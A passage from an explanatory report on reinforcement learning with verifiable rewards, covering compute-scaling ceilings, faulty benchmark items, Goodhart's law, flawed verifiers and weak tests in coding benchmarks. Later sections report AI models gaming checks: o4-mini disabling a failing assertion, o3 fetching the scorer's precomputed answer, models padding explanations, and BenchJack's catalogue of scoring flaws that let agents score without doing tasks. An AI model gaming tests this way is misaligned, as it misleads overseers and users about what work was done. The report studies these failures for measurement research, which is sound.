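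Verma concludes that the model solved too few of these bugs for reinforcement learning to build on, and that such training cannot give the model an ability it lacks. Verma's results support the first conclusion better than the second. Verma did not run a larger model under the same conditions, and 280 tasks is far fewer than the 8,000 bug-fixing problems DeepSeek used for R1. Verma also points out that other teams have trained competitive software agents with more varied tasks and more frequent feedback.

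### The compute curve and its ceiling

A run that gets past the barrier may still level off below the maximum. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied where this happens in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips used for training). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its average score on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

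R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning.
- R(C) is the score after spending it.
- R0 is the score before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling that the score approaches as C grows.
- Cmid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose R0 is 0.2, A is 0.7 and B is 1. At C = Cmid the score is 0.2 + 0.5/2 = 0.45. At nine times that compute it is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. At 99 times it is 0.695, and no amount of compute raises it above 0.7.

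In the one very long run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 100,000. In a comparison of several published recipes, the best had an estimated ceiling of 0.61. These were ordinary problems with checkable answers, so a particular model and recipe can have a ceiling far below 100% even on a fully verifiable benchmark.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. A different formula for the updates also raised it, as did training on more problems at a time and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices mainly affected how fast the score rose. These effects do not simply add up. When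 Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their final recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Repeating the same run three times gave estimates of A that varied by about 0.02.

Finding the ceiling takes a long run, because very different curves look alike at the start. When C is much smaller than Cmid, the formula is roughly

R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0) × (C/Cmid)^B

so a higher ceiling and a larger Cmid can cancel out. Take the example above, and compare it with a second model whose ceiling is 0.95 and whose Cmid is 1.5 times as large. At a tenth of the first model's Cmid, the scores are 24.5% and 24.7%, a difference that noise would easily hide. At nine times the first model's Cmid, they are 65% and 84%.

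Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had this difficulty when they trained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to play chess. Most of their reinforcement learning runs ended too early to show a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line, which assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, the models had learned to predict the moves of human games, as a language model learns to predict text. The better a model predicted these moves, the higher it scored on chess puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The runs were long enough to estimate the ceiling, A, for only one model size, and there too better pretraining went with a higher ceiling. A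 language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same general pattern in mathematics.

A smooth curve can also miss sudden changes. A curve fitted to the first 400 steps of the second stage in the factory puzzles would have given a ceiling close to zero. Averaging over thousands of varied problems probably smooths out such jumps, so the formula should be more reliable for a broad benchmark than for a narrow one.

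### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does, including whether the ceiling depends mainly on the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at pass@128.

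An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, while average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%. The model has become more reliable on A but can no longer solve B, a change researchers call sharpening.

A base model could reach the right number by luck in a hundred attempts, so Yue and colleagues read its working for the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. For 24 of the 25 that it had answered correctly, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They concluded that current RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, but did not claim that this holds for every possible form of reinforcement learning. Imitating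 a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

Even if they are right, scores can rise a long way. A published score is normally pass@1, and Yue and colleagues found a large gap between the trained models' pass@1 and the base models' pass@256. If a base model can solve 95% of a benchmark's items within 256 attempts, sharpening alone could in principle bring its score close to 95%, but it would not enable the model to solve items it never solves now.

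Later work suggests that this limit is not absolute. The clearest case is the factory puzzles, where the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving the whole test set. Failing every attempt on 100 puzzles cannot rule out an initial success rate of 1 in 5,000, but raising that to near-certainty is more than most people would mean by making an ability reliable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that models can forget easy problems as they learn hard ones. Pass@k measures only the net result, so a model may have learned to solve new problems even if its curve is flat or falling.

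Shen and colleagues could examine this process in chess because they could compute the probability a model gave to every legal move. Their results are consistent with both sides of the dispute. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes moved a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely.

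The outcome also seems to depend on what happens before and during training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found only sharpening when the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions. Reinforcement learning without that stage improved both pass@1 and pass@32. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by adding a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability, though some of that gain presumably comes from the teacher. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the range of problems a trillion-parameter model could solve grew early in training, before a long phase of sharpening.

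*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) disputes that the range can grow without a loss, arguing that every gain in pass@1 reduces pass@k. Experiments that stop at k = 32 or 256 would miss a loss that appears only at very large k. On balance, today's training usually seems to sharpen what the base model can already do, while new abilities seem possible but harder to get. Saturating a benchmark requires new abilities only for the items that the base model practically never solves.

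### The ceiling set by faulty items

Some of the remaining points may be out of reach for a reason that has nothing to do with training: as noted earlier, a faulty verifier costs even a perfect solver marks. Write rᵢ for the chance that the verifier rejects a correct answer to item i. The highest score that an honest solver can expect is then

honest ceiling = 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Suppose a programming benchmark has 500 items. Twenty have tests that no correct program can pass, so r is 1 for each. Another fifty have tests that require a detail the question doesn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message, and reject half of all correct programs. The honest ceiling is 1 − (20 + 25)/500, or 91%. SWE-bench Verified has both kinds of fault, so its honest ceiling is also below 100%.

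A score well above the honest ceiling is a warning sign. In the example, luck on the fifty ambiguous items would typically move a perfect solver's score by less than a point. A model that scored 95% would almost certainly have another source of information about what the tests accept, or a way of passing them without a correct program.

Faulty items do further harm if they are among the training problems. Suppose the answer key is wrong, and one rollout in a group of 16 gives the key's answer while the other 15 give the correct one. GRPO assigns the wrong rollout an advantage of +3.87 and makes the correct answer less likely. Training on such items for long enough may therefore raise a model's score above what it would get by answering every item correctly.

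A score that levels off at 91% could mean that the model can't solve the last 9% of the items, or that it solves them all and the verifier wrongly rejects its answers. The fitted curve would look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the rejected answers to find out which it is.

### Which limits move

The zero-reward barrier moves to harder problems as base models improve. If a new base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts instead of once in 10,000, the share of 16-rollout groups with a success rises from 0.16% to about 15%, and ordinary training can begin. The trap that Barzilai and colleagues describe should also become less common, since a model that makes fewer mistakes in its later steps benefits more from a correct first step. The fitted ceiling also rises with better pretraining, larger models and better recipes. Tang and colleagues, for example, found a higher ceiling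 for their trillion-parameter model than for one with 104 billion parameters.

A benchmark's items stay the same while base models improve, so the argument for saturation gets stronger over time. But the argument then depends on a series of better base models, each with its own reinforcement learning, rather than on reinforcement learning alone. A developer with one base model may still get stuck well below the maximum score, even with an unlimited budget.

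Faulty items put a ceiling on scores, and better models do not remove it. Even a better model cannot honestly answer a question that omits information needed to determine one answer. Only the benchmark's owner can raise the ceiling, by correcting or removing the faulty items.

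## Goodhart's law: how optimisation separates a score from its target

A score can rise while the ability it is supposed to measure stays the same. Researchers usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, although others made similar observations and did not all mean quite the same thing.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was especially bad for the measure the central bank had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that July, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control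 purposes". He later described the remark, in *Goodhart's law* (2018), as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April probably predict the number of weddings in June, and perhaps the number of births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, the policy would fail and the correlation would break, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

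In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics, now known as Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell arguably has priority over Goodhart. One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to teach struggling children and paid them according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

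The version people usually quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree. The more it becomes the expected result, the less it distinguishes between students. This could happen even if every student had honestly learned more, and it is close to what happens when a benchmark saturates.

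Strathern's sentence is too strong if taken literally. *Tulu 3* was trained to solve grade-school word problems, and its score on held-out problems still gave useful evidence of what it had learned. A more defensible claim is that optimisation can weaken the link between a measure and its target, to a degree that depends on how the two differ and how the score rose.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Each involves a goal and a measure of it. For a benchmark, the goal is some ability and the measure is the score.

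Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure is imperfect. Choosing the highest score selects partly for ability and partly for errors that happened to raise the score. In the earlier example, the team chose the highest-scoring of twenty equally able models on HumanEval. That case is extreme because the winner's lead was entirely luck.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose a programming problem has eight tests. When people write programs to solve the problem, nearly every program that passes all eight may be correct. A model in training may produce millions of programs, including some that treat the eight tested inputs as special cases and fail on everything else, so experience with human programs is poor evidence that the model's passing programs are correct.

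Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Across many models, contest mathematics scores may correlate with skill at reading scientific papers, because larger models tend to do both better. If a developer trains one model on contest tricks, its contest score will rise, but there is little reason to expect it to read papers better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. A company that knows which benchmarks its customers look at has a reason to train specifically for those benchmarks. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. RLVR has a similar structure, because the trainer rewards the model based on the verifier's verdict and the model may find a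 way to earn the reward that the trainer never considered.

These categories overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. A model that learns to pass eight tests without solving the problem could count as extremal, causal or adversarial Goodhart. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. Still, the distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends countering regressional Goodhart by choosing a measure more closely correlated with the target, and extremal Goodhart by stopping short of the most extreme scores. It suggests that secrecy may help against adversaries, at least if they are not too capable.

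### Ability plus error

The regressional case is easy to work out. Write

score = ability + error

where ability is the score a model would get from a perfect measurement. Suppose that ability varies across a large population of models with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that the error has a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, that it is unrelated to ability, and that both follow a normal distribution. Then

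expected ability = 60 + [25 / (25 + 25)] × (score − 60)

A model that scores 80 has an expected ability of 70. If one model leads another by ten points, its expected lead in ability is five points. In general, the share of a lead that we should expect to reflect ability is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and error. If the error had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, that share would be 96%.

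The top scorer is still the best choice here, even though its score overstates its ability. Choosing from more models also still yields a more able one. The top scorer among ten models would have an average score of about 71 and an average ability of about 65. Among a thousand models, those averages would be about 83 and 71.

Suppose a model has a score and an ability of 60, and training raises only the error. The model might learn, for example, which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Its score could climb to 90 while its ability stayed at 60. The formula would wrongly put its ability at 75, because it describes differences among models in the original population, and those differences don't reflect how training changed this model. No amount of data on past models would reveal the mistake.

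Real training probably raises both terms, and we cannot tell from the score alone how much each rose. Garrabrant recommends optimising one measure and checking the result on another whose errors are unrelated to the first's. A held-out test set partly does this, because luck on the training items does not carry over to new ones. But if the same verifier marks both sets, its mistakes can affect both scores, so the held-out set gives little protection against the verifier gap, the difference between what a verifier accepts and what the task's author intended.

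The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a few errors are enormous, and the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores.

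The result does not apply directly to benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100%, but something similar can happen. Suppose that one candidate model in a thousand scores 100% by exploiting the verifier, and that its ability is average. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates, there is a 99% chance that none of them exploits the verifier, and the developer gets a better model than by picking at random. With 10,000 candidates, the developer will almost certainly pick one that exploits the verifier. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that regressional Goodhart is fairly easy to correct with standard statistics, whereas extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it brings a sharp change in behaviour.

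Researchers saw scores diverge from goals in language models before RLVR became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised models against a learned reward while a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They point out that if longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation will then produce longer answers that are no better.

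### Flaws that do no harm

A flawed measure is harmless to optimise if it ranks answers in the same order as the target does, because both then have the same best answer. Suppose three answers have true values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and a harsh verifier halves them to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. GRPO, the training method described earlier, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for both sets of scores. The model therefore learns exactly what it would have learned from the true values. If the verifier gave the middle answer the highest mark, training would push the model towards that answer instead.

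A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 ranks answers correctly when it accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. It also has to do this for answers the model may produce later, because a verifier that ranks a base model's answers perfectly may fail on the strange ones that appear after a thousand training steps.

### Score inflation in schools

People trained for tests long before language models did, and education researchers have studied the effects closely. Daniel Koretz, then at the RAND Corporation, did much of this work. Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) described one of his projects as among the first studies of whether pressure to raise scores produces real learning. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) compared a district's results on its usual test with its results on unfamiliar tests of the same material. The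 pupils seemed to know much less on the unfamiliar tests.

The figures from Texas are clearer. The state used its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to decide who could graduate from high school. The results also affected how teachers and principals were evaluated, and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no consequences for pupils or schools.

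Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on TAAS, the state test, rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the group of pupils. On NAEP, a national test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. A gain of 0.13 would move a pupil from the middle of the 1994 distribution to about the 55th percentile, and a gain of 0.49 to about the 69th. If NAEP captured all the real improvement, between a quarter and a half of the TAAS gain came from better reading ability.

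That is a big assumption, because TAAS tested the Texas curriculum and NAEP a national one, so pupils could have learned things that only TAAS measured. Pupils may also have tried less hard on NAEP, though Klein and colleagues argue that this would affect all years about equally and so would not distort the gains. Some of the progress was real. Fourth-graders' NAEP mathematics scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole, but the TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998 were even larger.

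Texas wrote new TAAS questions every year, so pupils could not have earned the gains just by memorising old answers. But the format and content changed little, and teachers reported spending especially large amounts of class time on test preparation. There were also documented cases of cheating. Klein and colleagues did not try to measure how much each of these contributed to the gains.

Similarly, in Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. Teachers questioned for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

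*Source of Lake Wobegon* questions whether high stakes cause the inflation. It argues that the evidence is thin and relies heavily on the 1991 study, which identified neither the district nor the tests. Outsiders cannot check that study, so the criticism has some force. It applies less to the Texas comparison, which used public data from named tests, although comparing trends in one state cannot prove what caused them.

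### An experiment with a known true score

Education researchers can only compare one imperfect test with another, but in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true score exactly. This let them train a model on a flawed verifier and measure how the true score changed.

The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control policy, which allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can check them all and find, for any decision, every smallest set of features that settles the outcome regardless of the others. The model outputs the decision and, as its explanation, a list of the features responsible.

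The true score depends on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cited features that really matter to the decision. Recall is the share of a complete smallest set that the model cites, using whichever set fits best. The score combines them as

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features settle the decision. An explanation that cites just those three scores 1. One that cites them and five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, and scores about 0.55.

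Arunkumar and colleagues then made a series of flawed verifiers. The "sufficiency" verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so both explanations above get full marks. Another measures recall but not precision. An "outcome-only" verifier checks the decision without checking the reasons. Others make random mistakes about which features the model cited, treat similar features as the same, or work from a policy with a rule missing.

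Each verifier's selection error, measured before any training, is the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations that differ in true quality, with a tie counting as half. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, about chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each verifier, starting from a version that had learned the task from worked examples. The model's true score at the start was 0.731 on 96 cases from policies it never trained on. Where the table shows two final scores, they come from separate runs.

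| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random mistakes, 5% per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random mistakes, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Random mistakes, 30% per feature | 0.308 | 0.641 |
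| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871 on average. Training on the sufficiency verifier raised that verifier's score to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. In one late example it cited eight features where three were enough. Training on the recall-only verifier, which also does not penalise padding, had much the same effect, with that verifier's score reaching 0.974 and the true score falling to 0.692.

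With the outcome-only verifier, the score reached 1.000 almost immediately. In most groups, every rollout then had the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. The true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value. In this small example, the saturated score correctly showed that the model could state the decision, but not whether it could explain it.

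The verifier with a missing rule did no harm. Its own scores were low at the end of training, at 0.619 and 0.458 in two runs, but the true scores reached 0.875 and 0.840. It scored the explanations too low but mostly ranked them correctly. With a language model as judge, the true score rose to 0.865. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit this judge because its scores were too high at the start, but it ranked explanations fairly well, with a selection error of 0.090 on the training policies.

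### Why generous verifiers are worse

For the same selection error, verifiers that overrated explanations did more damage than verifiers that underrated them. Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true score after training on the exact verifier minus the true score after training on the flawed one. Their results roughly fit

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that gave the model anything to learn from. The constant β was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for harsh ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a usable signal in half the steps, the predicted damage is 0.18 for a generous verifier and about 0.08 for a harsh one.

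If a verifier gives high scores to some bad behaviour and the model sometimes behaves that way, those rollouts get positive advantages. Later groups then contain more of them, which moves the model further in the same direction. A verifier that gives low scores to some good answers wastes part of the training, but it doesn't usually push the model towards any particular bad answer.

Harsh verifiers can still do a lot of damage. In the table, random mistakes on 30% of the features left the true score slightly lower than one of the sufficiency runs did. However, a developer would have seen a sign of trouble in the noisy verifier's own score, which was only 0.456 at the end of training, while the sufficiency verifier's score was close to perfect.

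Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software, a second small model and several training set-ups. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten new runs, statistically clear in seven. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the difference. β also fell, to 0.565 and 0.175. Generous verifiers were still worse, but the formula cannot predict how much damage they would do elsewhere.

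The evidence has other limits. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters, every task involved access-control policies, and several verifiers had only one run in the original experiment. A test on 14 real policies also showed a weakness in F₁, the true score. The model that had learned to pad got the highest F₁ of any version, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happened to score well on those policies. A program can compute F₁ exactly, but F₁ is an imperfect measure of what a reader wants from an explanation.

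### How much verifier error is tolerable

Verifiers in ordinary use make many mistakes, and RLVR often works anyway. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. It distinguishes random errors, which the model cannot influence, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer.

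Random errors mainly weaken the signal. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − a − b

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, J is 0.7, and in a simple model the training signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect verifier. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information, and when J is negative, training on them pushes the AI model towards wrong answers.

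Models can sometimes learn even when J is very small. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But another model of similar size collapsed when researchers reversed 30%. In another study, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of the groups of rollouts lowered the score by less than two points, while reversing the rewards for 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

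These figures are more consistent with the access-control experiment than they seem. In that experiment, mistakes on 15% of features did serious damage, but each explanation involved ten features. The chance of at least one mistake was 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, so most rewards were partly wrong.

Systematic verifier errors can be much worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of arithmetic problems in which the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was correct. When the verifier instead accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit an error that worked only half the time, because doing so brought too little extra reward.

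In those experiments, the damage depended on the extra reward from the error multiplied by how often the model triggered it at the start. The zero-reward barrier therefore applies to exploits as well as to hard problems. But a low error rate before training provides only limited reassurance, because even a rare exploit can quickly become common once the model finds it.

Common verifiers tend to err in different directions. Answer keys in mathematics mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Test suites for programs also tend to err by accepting incorrect solutions. This suggests that the verifier gap is a bigger problem for developers in programming, or with a language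 model as judge, than in contest mathematics.

Even so, it is unclear whether rejecting correct answers is always safer than accepting wrong ones when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite programming experiments in which wrongly accepted answers did more harm than wrongly rejected ones at the same J, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of GSM8K that found the opposite.

A verifier's error rate can also change as the model improves. In one study in the review, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Better models make more plausible mistakes, so a developer who measures the verifier's error rate only before training may underestimate what it will be by the end. The developer would do better to repeat the measurement on the model's latest answers.

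## Passing the check without doing the task

One task in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, concerns how Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, sends a database password to another program. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of weak tests in that benchmark, a correct solution must first convert the password to text. The task's original test tries only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches (sets of code changes) that leave out the conversion still pass.

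### A hack, an error or a faulty test

The test is clearly at fault, since it omits the one case in which the conversion matters. It is harder to tell whether the patches are also hacks. A model that overlooked passwords in other forms, as a human programmer might, would submit the same code as a model that worked out what the test covers and did only that much. If the task description never mentions such passwords, someone could even argue that the patches meet all its requirements.

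A patch counts as reward hacking only if it exploits the verifier gap, rather than benefiting from it through an accidental omission. The clearest signs of exploitation are code that treats the tested values as special cases, changes to the scoring files, and use of an answer the model was not supposed to see. CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, reports that in one of its own tests, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (a line that stops the program when something has gone wrong). The model disabled the assertion and left the cause of the failure in place, which is difficult to explain as an oversight.

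The distinction makes no difference to someone reading a benchmark score, because either way the score counts an unsolved task as solved. NIST argues that the evaluator's intent, not the model's, matters for measurement. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The distinction matters more for predicting what will happen after the test is fixed. A better test exposes an error for good, but a model that looks for gaps may find another.

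A model that passes a check without doing the task sometimes appears able to tell the difference. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, the evaluation group METR describes asking OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a numerical calculation. The model instead retrieved the answer that the scoring program had already computed. When METR then asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

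### Weak tests and inflated scores

Gaps like the one in the Django test are common even where designers have tried to avoid them. *Veritas* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written tests that should accept any working solution, and judged its tests the strongest official verifiers in the comparison. For each of 106 tasks, the researchers took the reference solution, removed one block of changed lines at a time, and ran the tests on what remained. On 36 tasks (34%), at least one of these incomplete patches still passed. When they removed single lines instead, at least one patch passed on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so the researchers relied on the figure for blocks. Some of the removed blocks may also have been unimportant.

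The effect on a score is easy to estimate. Let s be the share of tasks that a model truly solves and w the share with weak tests. Suppose weak tests are equally common among the tasks it solves and those it doesn't, and that the model gets past every one of them. Then

score = s + (1 − s) × w

A model that truly solves 60% of the tasks could therefore score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.34, or about 74%. If it got past only half of the weak tests on the tasks it can't solve, it would score about 67%. Both figures assume that weak tests are equally common among the tasks the model can and can't solve. If all the weak tests belonged to tasks it can't solve, it could score 94%, and if they all belonged to tasks it solves, it would score 60%.

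The inflation shrinks as the model improves. Under the same assumptions, a model that truly solves 95% of the tasks would score at most about 97%. So scattered weak tests distort middling scores more than high ones. They can't raise a model's score to 100% by themselves, because the model still has to solve the tasks that have sound tests. But at every level of ability, they could count about a third of the model's failures as successes.

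The share of patches that wrongly pass is lower than the share of tasks that could let one through, and estimates of it depend heavily on the method. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one early agent, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed, and a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. SWE-ABS used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests had missed, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches by the 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

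A stronger test can also be wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found that 53 had new tests that depended on details of the reference solution. The team revised or removed these tests because they would reject correct patches that work differently. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two people judged 15 patches that language models had flagged as wrongly accepted, without knowing the models' verdicts. One person judged 10 incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect. Fifteen patches are too few to correct the SWE-ABS figure, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches were probably correct.

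The same work suggests a more cautious way to repair the tests. When the researchers had an input on which a flagged patch failed, they turned it into a new test. They kept the test only if the reference solution and every unflagged patch passed it. This produced 493 new tests for 143 tasks. The method catches only the kinds of mistakes found in the collected patches, but it is less likely to reject an unusual correct answer.

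All of these audits examined older patches. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed a top score of 97%, for Claude Opus 5, and the company had stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores had saturated. The SWE-ABS figures don't show how many of the later patches are wrong.

### Flaws in the scoring program

A weak test lets a wrong answer pass on one task, but a flaw in the program that runs the tests can let wrong answers pass on every task. Then w equals 1, and a model with no relevant ability can score 100%.

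In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in ten benchmarks for agents, meaning models that act on a computer over many steps. They built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where its scoring program handles anything a tested model could have changed. It then searches those places for known types of flaws. Finally, it tries to build an attack that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The attack must follow the benchmark's normal procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

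BenchJack produced a working attack on all ten benchmarks and a near-perfect score on nine. It found 219 separate flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes:

- The tested agent and the scoring program share an environment, so the agent can alter things that the scoring depends on.
- The reference answers are somewhere the agent can reach.
- The scoring program runs code or processes data that the agent supplied.
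- Text in an answer can influence a language model that acts as judge.
- The scoring program matches text too loosely.
- The scoring rules give full marks for something easier than the task.
- The scoring program accepts results that the agent could have changed.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

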